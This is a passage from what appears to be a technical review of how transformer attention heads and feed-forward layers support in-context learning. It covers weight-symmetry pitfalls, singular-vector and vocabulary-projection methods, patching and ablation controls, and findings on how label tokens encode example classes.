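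Their task adds noise to the character sequences that Bietti and colleagues used. With probability $\alpha$, a fixed noise token follows the trigger character instead of that sequence's target character. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. Its best prediction gives the noise token probability $\alpha$ and the target $1-\alpha$. The model can learn to predict the noise token from the trigger alone, but it has to get the target from the context.

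Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with $\alpha = 0.5$, 65 ordinary characters and sequences of 256 tokens. Within a few training steps, the model predicted the noise token with high probability, but it took longer to learn to retrieve the target. The finished model gave the noise token a probability of about one half, as it should. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, which had stored almost all of the noise, the probability of the correct target rose to about 0.98.

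The second attention layer learned to attend to targets that follow the trigger and to skip noise tokens in the same position. A model trained without noise attends to whatever follows the trigger. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on noisy sequences, its attention moved away from the noise tokens.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns first

A simplified model with one attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer explains the order. All trained weights start at zero. At the final position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger, so every training sequence adjusts the layer's response to the same input. One gradient step with step size $\eta$ gives the noise token a lead of about $\eta\alpha$ over the other characters, because each of them is the correct answer in only a small fraction of sequences.

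The value matrix instead receives the average of the whole sequence, because attention is still uniform. With $N$ equally likely characters, the averages of two sequences have an inner product of only about $1/N$, so what the value matrix learns from one sequence carries over to another at about $1/N$ of the strength. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to predict the noise reliably grows only logarithmically with $N$ for the feed-forward layer, but roughly in proportion to $N$ for the value matrix.

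Once the feed-forward layer accounts for the noise, attending to noise tokens reduces the loss less than attending to targets does. In the limit of infinite data, one more step on the key-query weights makes attention prefer positions after the trigger and, within those positions, prefer targets to noise tokens. The second preference is weaker, of order $N^{-4}$ compared with $N^{-3}$. These results cover only the first training steps of a simplified model, so the evidence that the division between the feed-forward and attention layers lasts comes from the experiments.

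### When only the value matrix can store the noise

Without a feed-forward layer, the value matrix has to hold both associations, and they end up in different directions. Chen and colleagues prove this for a single matrix with two possible targets. A short calculation shows why it happens. By symmetry, the scores for the correct target, the other target and the noise token are

$$s - n, \qquad -s - n, \qquad 2n$$

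The number $s$ measures how strongly the matrix distinguishes between the targets, and $n$ measures how strongly it favours noise regardless of the target. Training increases $s$ without limit because the other target is never correct. The noise probability has to stay at $\alpha$, so $n$ must also grow, to about $s/3$.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $s = 6$, $n$ is about 1.7. The scores are 4.3, −7.7 and 3.4, and the noise token has a probability of 30%. Removing the noise part changes the scores to 6, −6 and 0 and lowers the noise token's probability to about 0.25%. The noise part is the weaker of the two parts, so an approximation that keeps only the strongest direction of the matrix removes it. In the theorem, the noise probability of the reduced matrix falls as $t^{-1/2}$ with training time $t$, while the full matrix keeps predicting noise at the rate $\alpha$.

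So a value matrix can store a frequent association unrelated to the prompt's task alongside the information it retrieves from the context. If the association depends only on the last token, a feed-forward layer can store it instead. This might not have solved the problem in Bu and colleagues' model, where the unwanted association connects the examples to the answer and the feed-forward layer receives information about the examples only through attention.

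### Tests in language models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia-1B by applying LASER to feed-forward weights. LASER is an existing method that approximates a weight matrix using only its strongest directions. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30.

Another test used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. At first, Pythia assigns all words about the same probability. Between roughly 10 and 1,000 training steps, it predicts "the" and assigns the two names nearly equal probabilities. After about 2,000 steps, it predicts the correct name. At 14,000 steps, the correct name is 2.3 times as likely as "the", and LASER raises this ratio to 12.3.

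The names test reasoning from context better than the Madrid example does, because the link between Madrid and Spain is not in the prompt and the model must have learned it during training. Chen and colleagues count the Madrid example as reasoning from context because the answer depends on more than the last word, but the result mainly shows that the method suppresses generic words.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of worked examples in the prompt.

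| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3 with LASER | 66.1 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with LASER | 46.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 53.8 |

With four and eight examples in the prompt, both models did worse after LASER removed these directions, and so did the instruction-tuned version of Llama. If the directions held only generic associations, removing them should not have hurt performance, so some of what LASER removes must be useful for these problems. The clean split in the two-layer model is therefore at best a tendency in larger models.

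## Methods for finding what output-value weights encode

In the small models of the earlier sections, features and labels have known positions in a vector, so the entries of an output-value map show what it passes on. A language model's residual stream has no such layout. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual entries of a weight matrix therefore mean little, and researchers need less direct tests.

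These tests can support three different claims: that a vector contains some information, that a weight matrix transmits it, and that the model's answer depends on it. A head with two-entry vectors shows how the claims come apart. Let $x = (f, y)$, where $f = \pm 1$ is the class of an input and $y = \pm 1$ is its label, and let

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

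Because $W_V$ is the identity, the value vector $W_V x$ equals $x$, and a probe (a simple classifier) can decode the class from it perfectly. But the head's output is $(0, y)$, which contains no information about the class. If $W_O$ were also the identity, the head would transmit the class. Even then, in a one-layer model whose answer is the label entry, the answer wouldn't depend on the class.

### Many pairs of weights, one product

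As the first section noted, $W_O$ can undo any invertible change to $W_V$, so a head's output fixes only their product. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) both show this by inserting an invertible matrix $S$ and its inverse between the two:

$$(W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V$$

With $S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, the weights in the example become

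$$W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O' W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Read alone, $W_V'$ seems to blend class and label, yet the head still passes on only the label. The product is therefore the object to interpret. (The random permutations that Lutz and colleagues used deal with a different ambiguity, in the coordinates of the residual stream.)

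The same freedom affects gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the case where $S$ is a single positive number. Multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and dividing $W_O$ by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged but makes the gradient on $W_V$ ten times smaller and the gradient on $W_O$ ten times larger. A ranking of heads by the size of either gradient therefore partly reflects an arbitrary scale. The gradient with respect to the product, $g\,\bar p^\top$ in the earlier derivation, does not depend on this scale.

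### Comparing the product with known directions

If we know the direction $d$ that separates two labels at the label token and the direction $e$ that later layers need, the cosine between $W_O W_V d$ and $e$ measures whether the head turns $d$ into $e$. Proposition 4.5 of Li and colleagues concerns cosines, with directions supplied by their data model. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the directions, for example by subtracting the average activation for one label from the average for the other.

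Small cosines can be meaningful in a high-dimensional space because two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for $n = 2{,}500$. Gao and Gao give a baseline of 0.015 for Qwen3-4B, the model they study most closely.

A cosine well above this level shows that the head would transmit the direction if it attended to a token that contains it. Whether it ever attends to such a token depends on the key-query map. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that the head drops the label, because the output-value map may write the label in another direction that later layers can use. One way to check is to multiply the output-value map by a later layer's input weights, which gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

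### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition needs no directions in advance. It splits the map into a sum of one-dimensional parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The head measures how much of $v_k$ its input contains, multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_k \ge 0$ and writes the result along $u_k$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this interpretation to CLIP, a model of images and text. To interpret a direction that a head writes in a language model, researchers multiply it by the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores, and list the highest-scoring words.

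Papers that write vectors as rows swap the roles of $u_k$ and $v_k$, so it helps to check which set a paper projects. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the product in the order used here and project the vectors they call $V$. If the product acts on column vectors, these are the directions the head reads, not those it writes.

Some heads give coherent word lists. *Traveling Words* (2023) found heads for places, for jobs and industries, and for punctuation, but no pattern in layer 0 and only one interpretable head in layer 5. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found that the word lists of specialised heads matched the text on which those heads are active. This match is better evidence than a word list alone, but it does not show that the model's predictions depend on those words.

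The decomposition does not fix the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$, because reversing both leaves the map unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats each direction and its opposite as separate features. Taking the top three vectors from each head's four matrices, in both directions, gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. An automated procedure explains each feature from the 16 text examples that activate it most, then scores the explanation on 28 examples, 20 of which are random and do not activate the feature.

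Equal strengths cause a more serious problem, because any rotation of the corresponding vectors is then equally valid. The map that Lutz and colleagues recovered multiplies seven features by the same number, so the decomposition would return seven arbitrary mixtures of those features. When strengths are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors.

The singular vectors also have to be orthogonal, even if the directions the model uses are not. Suppose a head copies two labels whose vectors $q^+$ and $q^-$ have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5:

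$$W_O W_V = q^+ (q^+)^\top + q^- (q^-)^\top$$

Its singular vectors point along $q^+ + q^-$, with singular value 1.5, and $q^+ - q^-$, with singular value 0.5. The top vector captures what the labels have in common, so examining it alone would miss the direction that distinguishes them.

The top few singular vectors of a head's output-value weights can show some of what the head is able to write, but not everything. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares weight matrices in pretrained transformers with random ones and finds learned structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad et al., 2025) finds that parts of known circuits act strongly along a few specific directions, some of which remain hard to interpret.

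### Reading a head's output as words

The same projection works on the vector that a head would pass on from a particular token. With $E_u$ as the unembedding, the word distribution for position $j$ is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(E_u\, W_O W_V\, x_j)$$

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, applied this to GPT2-large with the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:". The model answers "foo", the label for numbers. The table lists some of the top words for one head in layer 22.

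| Label token | Value-output vector | Key vector |
|---|---|---|
| bar, after "love" | BAR, Barron, Barrett, Band | kisses, goddess, love, charms |
| bar, after "like" | BAR, Barron, Barrett, Baron | style, oriented, like, Lover, foo |
| foo, after "eight" | foo, Foo, FO, Fresno | foo, blah, english, height, neigh |
| foo, after "two" | foo, Foo, fo, FDR | foo, infinity, three, two, twelve |

The value-output vectors contain the label. Words such as Barron and Fresno resemble the labels in spelling rather than meaning, which suggests that the head passes on the token's identity.

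The word lists for the keys are less consistent. After "love" and "two", they contain words related to the input. After "eight", the list has no numbers, only words that look like "eight", and "foo" appears in the key of a "bar" token. A key also has too few dimensions to multiply by the unembedding, so it must first be mapped back to the model's hidden dimension. Mapping it with $W_Q^\top$ gives a result that doesn't depend on how the key-query map is split into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, while the result of using $W_K^\top$ does depend on the split.

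Vocabulary projection works best for late heads, because their output goes through little further processing before the final answer. A middle-layer head may encode a class in a direction that only later keys use and that resembles no word, so a vector can carry label information even when its projection is unreadable. A readable projection shows what the head would pass on from a given token, but it doesn't show whether the final answer depends on that information.

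### Overlap between heads

If several heads attend to the same tokens, they may pass on the same information or different parts of it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, test this by comparing the subspaces that heads read and write. For a head with the output-value map $W$, the matrix $W^\top W$ describes what it reads and $WW^\top$ what it writes. They compare two such matrices $A$ and $B$ with a cosine:

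$$\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert B \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two match up to a scale factor and 0 if they have no directions in common. The comparison gives more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary a lot, since overlap in directions with no data has no effect.

Two heads can read from the same subspace and write to the same subspace but map between them differently. In the two-entry example, one head could copy class to class and label to label, while another copies class to label and label to class. Both overlaps would be 1, but the cosine between the maps would be 0. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare the maps too.

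Unrelated heads also overlap by chance. For random matrices without the data weighting, the expected value is about

$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}} + d_{\text{head}} + 1} = \frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.14$$

No formula gives the weighted overlap expected by chance, so the paper estimates it by simulating random matrices. Among heads that attend to recent tokens in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the overlap in what the heads read was close to chance or slightly below it, and the overlap in what they write was close to chance or slightly above it. The paper describes these effects as very weak. Even a strong overlap would show only that two heads use the same channels, not what those channels contain.

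They also split each weight matrix into many simple parts and found that single parts of the value and output matrices often extend over several heads, even though these parts have specialised roles. One head's output-value map may then be a fragment of a larger mechanism, so a single head may be the wrong unit to analyse.

### Patching keys and values separately

Showing that an answer depends on an activation requires an intervention. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, stores an activation, and inserts it at the same position while the model processes another prompt. Gao and Gao measure the effect on the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

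One method uses pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one deliberate change, for example to one example's sentence or to the query. Other pairs swap the two labels throughout. Because the rest of the prompt is the same, any difference in the answer comes from the change. A third kind of pair replaces a sentence with another of the same class and length to test whether wording alone affects the answer.

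Patching keys changes where a head attends, and patching values changes what it receives from there. In the small example from the first section, the query matches the first of two examples, and the head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Patched activations | Attention weights | Labels received | Averaged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9, 0.1 | +1, −1 | +0.8 |
| values, from a prompt with the labels exchanged | 0.9, 0.1 | −1, +1 | −0.8 |
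| keys, from a prompt with the inputs exchanged | 0.1, 0.9 | +1, −1 | −0.8 |
| both | 0.1, 0.9 | −1, +1 | +0.8 |

Patching either the keys or the values alone reverses the answer, but patching both restores it, so patching them together can hide a mechanism that separate patches reveal. In Gao and Gao's models, swapping the labels affects the answer mainly through the values at label tokens, while changing the sentences affects it mainly through the keys.

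Some patches succeed in any model, even an untrained transformer with random weights. When Gao and Gao exchanged the labels and patched the keys and values of the label tokens in every layer, they reproduced the full change in Qwen's margin, −7.18 nats. This result was guaranteed because all other tokens are the same in both prompts, so they start with the same vectors. In each layer, they then receive the same keys and values as in the other prompt, so their vectors continue to match up to the answer. Only narrower patches, limited to some layers or to keys or values alone, provide information about what the model has learned.

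A successful narrow patch shows that the difference in the patched activations is enough to change the answer. It does not show that the head's own weights created the difference, because a value in layer 25 depends on the outputs of all earlier layers. A patch can also affect more than one head. In Qwen3-4B, the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, so a patched value reaches four heads. Gao and Gao trace the effect further by repeating a patch while holding a later component at its original value. If the effect disappears, it had passed through that component.

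### Ablation and its controls

Ablation removes a component's contribution and so tests whether the model needs it. Yu and Ananiadou set the weights of individual heads to zero in Llama-7B and GPT-J. In each model they identified six heads that favour the answer foo and six that favour bar. They report that intervening in these heads, about 1% of the total, lowers average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The results for each label lead to a different interpretation:

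| Model and ablated heads | Accuracy when foo is correct | Accuracy when bar is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, foo heads | 86.0% → about 0% | 89.0% → 99.2% |
| Llama, bar heads | 86.0% → 99.3% | 89.0% → 35.4% |
| GPT-J, foo heads | 81.4% → 10.6% | 94.1% → 99.9% |
| GPT-J, bar heads | 81.4% → 98.9% | 94.1% → 51.4% |

The 24.4% figure is the average of the four cases in which the ablated heads favour the correct label. Without its "foo" heads, Llama answers "bar" almost every time, so its accuracy over both labels is about 50%, which is chance. The heads strongly affect which label Llama chooses, but accuracy on one label overstates how much its overall accuracy falls without them.

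Each prompt contains two examples of one class, then two of the other, then a query of the second class, so a model that repeated the last label would score 100%. The GPT2-large prompt has the same order. These ablations therefore show that the heads help to produce the label, but not that they select it by comparing classes.

Removing heads can also harm the model's performance in general, so Gao and Gao compare each selected group with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The layers need to match because late heads affect the answer more directly than early ones. Gao and Gao also select heads on one set of prompts and test them on a new set, since the heads with the largest measured effects rank high partly by chance.

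A null result for a single head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter if other heads do similar work. For unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, the single-head effects on prompts with rare-word labels add up to −0.01 nats, but removing all of the heads together lowers the margin by 0.36 nats. This is partly because removing some of the heads alone raises the margin, but removing them once the others are gone does not.

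### The choice of replacement value

A stricter test keeps only the selected heads and replaces the output of all the others. If the model still gives the same answer, the selected heads are enough to produce it. Gao and Gao kept the late feed-forward layers and replaced head outputs only at the query position. All other positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the label tokens but not how those tokens acquired their content.

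To remove about a thousand heads, Gao and Gao first replaced each head's output with its average over natural text, and later with its output on another prompt of the same kind with the same pair of labels. The labels were either rare words, such as zorp and quil, or arbitrary ones, such as foo and bar. The table gives the remaining margin in nats.

| Heads kept | Natural-text averages: rare / arbitrary | Matched prompts: rare / arbitrary |
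|---|---|---|
| all | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| selected | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| random | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
| none | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages over natural text, keeping the selected heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none. These averages are 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than averages over the test prompts are. Replacing so many outputs at once gives the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and they fail regardless of which heads are kept. Without the random-head control, one might have concluded that the selected heads were the wrong ones.

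With matched prompts, the selected heads clearly beat both controls. The group had grown from 67 to 79 heads by then, so comparing the two columns does not isolate the effect of the replacement value. This change does not affect the finding that the first test failed to separate any of the groups. Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. By their figures, the heads keep 59% for rare words and 49% for arbitrary labels with another prompt's outputs, and 77% and 60% with averages over matched prompts.

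The replacement prompt has to match the original's labels. The dataset stores each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and an early version of the test took its replacement from the next row. For arbitrary labels, that row had the same sentences and query with another pair of labels, so the "removed" heads still supplied information about the correct class. As a result, the 79 heads appeared to outperform the full model by 0.49 nats, although with a proper match they did worse than it by 0.28 nats. In a dataset with meaningful labels, the next row had the two labels swapped, so the same mistake supplied evidence for the wrong answer.

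Even with a good replacement, the share of the margin kept is an imperfect measure of completeness. Some heads reduce the margin for the correct label, so leaving them out raises it. On arbitrary labels, a later group of 189 heads had a margin 0.89 nats larger than the full model's. A group can therefore score near 100% while missing both helpful and harmful heads, if their effects cancel.

### Moving an activation to a different task

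A head can pass several of these tests without carrying the content they seem to reveal. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that ask the model to add or subtract times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. A probe could also read task information from the heads' outputs. For the leading head, restoring its normal output at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the damage.

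To test whether this head's output encodes whether to add or subtract, Quirke moved it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. But moving in the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats, so the effect did not depend on the operation. The head seems to carry some broader state of the prompt that the model needs for the task.

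Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and the heads' outputs did not cleanly transfer the computation in any of those tested. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons and dates, not learning labels from examples. As a check on the method, Quirke also added known task vectors to prompts that didn't specify a task, and these changed the answer. The method can therefore detect some portable representations, but a failed transfer into a prompt that already specifies another task does not prove that none exists.

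## How language models write an example's class into its label token

Gao and Gao find that heads in the middle layers write the class of each example's sentence into its label token. On their account, the residual stream at that token then contains both the label's identity and the sentence's class. Later heads read the class through their key weights, which they use to determine where to attend, and read the label through their value weights. Earlier work had shown that label tokens matter, but not what information they contain or how later heads use it.

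### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four text classification datasets. They scored each attention connection by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Connections from the text to the label words scored high in early layers, while connections from the label words to the answer position dominated in late layers. They then stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but doing it in the last five hardly changed them.

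A compression test gives better evidence that label words hold information beyond their own identity. Wang and colleagues replaced the examples in the prompt with a few of their tokens, supplied either as plain text or as the vectors the model had computed for them in the full prompt. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full prompt.

| What replaces the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
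|---|---|---|
| Text of label words and formatting | 51% | 53% |
| Vectors of formatting and random other words | 49% | 49% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 58% | 71% |
| Vectors of formatting and label words | 79% | 89% |

The two models averaged only 52% and 57% accuracy on these tasks, and they guessed at random when the labels were arbitrary letters. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the attention tests with the labels A and B on LLaMA-33B, which reached 83% accuracy on movie-review sentences. The attention tests gave similar results.

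Blocking the label words' attention removes all the information they collect at once, so it doesn't identify what that information is. In one experiment on a dataset of question types, GPT2-XL most often confused the types whose label words had similar key vectors, which suggests that the keys carry class information. But the labels were ordinary words such as "description" and "entity", so their keys could have been similar because of the words themselves rather than information collected from the examples.

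### Encode, merge and retrieve

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-step mechanism. First, the token just before a label, such as the colon in "sentiment:", collects a representation of the text. Attention heads then copy this representation into the label token, where it merges with the label. At the query, later heads attend to label tokens whose merged content resembles the query and copy that content to the answer position. The last two steps extend the induction head to whole texts. In the original version, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the first head copies only the previous token.

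To test the merging step, Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a text's class from the colon token in Llama 3 70B. In the middle layers, the same classifier also worked on label tokens, even when the researchers had replaced the correct label with a wrong one. A label token therefore encodes the class of its text separately from the label itself. Attention heads attend to the preceding token about as strongly at ordinary tokens as at label tokens, which suggests that pretraining produces a general copying operation that in-context learning uses.

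Cho and colleagues also tested whether the copied class matters for the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% with four examples, they cut one type of attention connection in every layer:

| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From an example's text to the token before its label | −30.6 |
| From that token to the label | −3.4 |
| From label tokens to the answer position | −10.2 |
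| None, but no examples in the prompt | −17.9 |

Cutting the same number of random connections lowered performance by at most 1.6 points. The merging step thus has a real but surprisingly small effect. One possible reason is that the label token can still attend directly to the text after the merging connections are cut. Another is that the labels were meaningful words such as "positive", so the model could answer many queries without matching them to examples.

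Cho and colleagues argue against the direct route. They tested prompts in which the correct label never appeared and cut the connections from each text to the token before its label. Accuracy fell almost to zero, which they would not expect if label tokens collected the text themselves. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, point out that cutting a connection by setting it to zero also removes any sign that the prompt follows a template. In Gemma-2 2B, they instead replaced keys and values with those from a prompt with the same format but random words. A direct connection from an input to its label was then largely sufficient, so the tokens between them were not needed to carry the input. They caution that their prompts separated input and label with punctuation, whereas Cho and colleagues used a word. The heads that Gao and Gao identify also attend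 from the label token directly to the words of its sentence, so the direct route seems more likely for prompts with an arrow.

To test whether the proposed route is enough by itself, Bakalova and colleagues kept only the connections from each input to its own label, from the labels to the answer position and from the query to the answer position. On three of five tasks, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy. On the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals, it kept less than 60%. With ten examples, adding connections between the inputs or labels of different examples brought every task to at least 90%. A label token's content can therefore depend on earlier examples as well as its own. These tasks have a different answer for each input, so the result may not hold for prompts with only two labels.

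### Changing one sentence

Gao and Gao tested what information a label token holds and which side of attention reads it. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. Their prompts contain up to twelve examples from two classes, such as animals and food, good and bad reviews, or English and Spanish. Some prompts use nonsense words that end in "om" or "ak". The labels are usually invented or arbitrary words, so their meaning doesn't reveal the class.

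In the main experiment, they replace one sentence in a six-example prompt with a sentence of the other class and keep its label. For example, a "foo" that followed a compliment now follows a complaint. In Qwen, this lowers the margin by 2.87 nats, which divides the odds of the correct label by about 18. They then rerun the original prompt with activations from the changed prompt patched in at the label tokens.

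This patch is informative because the label tokens are the same in both prompts. Any difference in their keys or values must have come from the changed sentence through attention.

| Change or patch in Qwen3-4B | Effect on margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sentence of the other class | −2.87 |
| Patch at label tokens, layers 21–29 | −2.35 |
| Patch of keys only, eight sharpest reader heads | −0.55 |
| Patch of values only, eight sharpest reader heads | +0.10 |
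| Different sentence of the same class | +0.08 |

In their main text, Gao and Gao attribute the −2.35 nats in the second row to keys alone, but their full list of results describes the patch as keys and values together. The evidence for separating keys from values therefore comes from the eight reader heads, the later heads that attend from the query to matching label tokens. Patching their keys lowers the margin, as expected, while patching their values raises it slightly. These heads account for only about a fifth of the full effect, so the claim that the other heads in these layers also read the class through their keys is an inference.

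The last row shows that a sentence's wording has little effect on the answer. The row's 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.23, and no patch from a same-class sentence moved the margin by more than 0.06. The label token may still store details of the sentence that don't affect the answer.

The sentence change had a much smaller effect in the other two models, −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama. Those averages cover 432 prompts, compared with 176 for Qwen, so part of the difference may come from the prompts. In Llama, the researchers also patched label tokens in one group of seven layers at a time. The effect was −0.15 nats for layers 7–13 and the same for layers 14–20, compared with −0.02 for the first group and −0.04 for the last. This fits their account, in which early layers have not yet written the class and late layers no longer need to read it. The researchers count the finding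 as replicated in Llama, but they patched keys and values together, so these results show which layers matter without showing whether the class is read through the keys or the values.

### Which heads do the writing

Gao and Gao find about twenty writer heads in layers 10–23. Each attends from a label token to the words of the preceding sentence and adds class information to the label token's residual stream. No writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for between 64% and 92%. However, ablating six named writer heads has no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

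This null result weakens the claim that these particular heads are special. Attention heads must still write the class into the label token, because it can get there only through attention. If no head carries more than 5% of the effect and the effects add up, six heads carry at most 30%, and other heads may make up for the loss. But if the named heads wrote most of the class information, removing six of them should still do more damage than removing six random heads. Perhaps many heads outside the list write the class too.

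The 64% to 92% figure shows that the outputs of these heads are enough to change most of what the label token passes on, but not that the model needs them. A better test of need would ablate all twenty heads at the label tokens and compare the result with ablating twenty random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao report no such test, and their test with 79 retained heads covers only the query position. They also list no writer test for Llama.

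In a small three-layer transformer built with hand-set weights, removing the heads that write the class reduces the margin to zero. But that model has no other heads that could do the same job, so the result shows that the design can work, but not that Qwen depends on it. There is good evidence that attention in the middle layers writes the class, and much weaker evidence about which heads are involved.

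### One class direction per task

For each task, the writers' outputs differ between the two classes along a single direction, $u$. The same direction works for both labels. On new prompts, the sign along $u$ gives the correct class in 95% to 100% of cases. A simplified description of the residual stream at label token $j$ is therefore

$$r_j = e_j + c_j\, u$$

where $e_j$ represents the label and $c_j$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. Changing the sentence reverses $c_j$ but leaves $e_j$ as it was.

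The class written into a label token affects how much attention a head gives that token, but not which label the head picks up from it. Suppose a prompt has one positive example labelled foo and one negative example labelled bar, and the query is positive. Let a reader head give each label token a score of $0.5\,c_j$ and pass on only its label vector $e_j$. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the softmax gives foo a weight of 0.73 and bar 0.27. If a negative sentence replaces the one labelled foo, both scores are −0.5, and the head passes on the same two label vectors with equal weights of 0.5.

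The writer heads copy a sentence's features into its label token, just as the first layer had to copy an input's features in the small models of the first section. Their output-value maps are fixed after training, yet $u$ differs from task to task. The simplest explanation is that the maps copy many features at once. A sentence about food would leave a topic direction in the label token, a complaint would leave a sentiment direction, and later heads would use whichever matches the query. The unselective copying that Cho and colleagues observed supports this explanation. However, Gao and Gao measured the writer heads' outputs and do not report whether the output-value weights map class features in the sentence onto $u$.

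Gao and Gao also added $u$ to label tokens by hand in SmolLM3, on tasks that the model could not learn from examples. In this test they steered the query's class as well. Adding the whole amount at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and spreading it over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 but increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. They conclude that each layer reads and reshapes what the previous ones wrote. A large addition at one layer may also push the residual stream outside its usual range, which would explain why the single-layer gain fell.

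### Features that never bind

Some rules never bind in these models, meaning that labels don't become linked to classes however many examples the prompt contains. These include word parity (odd or even), the third letter of a word and rules about digits. Gao and Gao found no layer in which a linear direction at the arrow separated the two classes for these rules. Features that did bind became readable there fairly early, with language readable by layer 8 and topic and sentiment by layer 13. This pattern makes sense if writers can only copy a class the model has already computed from the sentence, but Gao and Gao acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

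They then supplied the missing class by adding a class direction, at layer 16 of Qwen, to the query and to the label tokens of examples in the query's class. Accuracy on word parity rose from 50%, which is chance, to 71%. Accuracy barely changed when they added the direction only to the label tokens or only to the query, or when they used a random direction. Adding the class direction to the label tokens of examples in the wrong class made the answers worse.

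The later heads can therefore use class information in the label tokens even when the model can't learn the rule on its own. The researchers have to know the classes to mark the right examples, so the experiment doesn't teach the model parity. The model still gets 29% of the answers wrong, so a single added direction is a poor substitute for what it normally writes into those tokens.

Other experiments suggest that which rules a model can learn depends on the set-up. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-7B label strings of letters 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The model reached 78% accuracy on strings made of just two letters, and 64% on a separate rule that labelled digits 1 if they were 5 or higher. These labels may have helped because they were less arbitrary than foo and bar, with 1 always marking the larger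 quantity.

Zheng and colleagues also patched the vectors at the label tokens into a prompt with other strings and random labels. Accuracy on the two-letter strings was 66%. The labels alone could not have conveyed the rule, so the patched vectors must have contained something about the original strings. Removing information about exact string length from these vectors reduced accuracy sharply in early layers but only slightly in the middle layers. In the middle layers, the label tokens seem to hold a more abstract property, perhaps just whether a string is long or short.

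## How language models copy a label to the answer position

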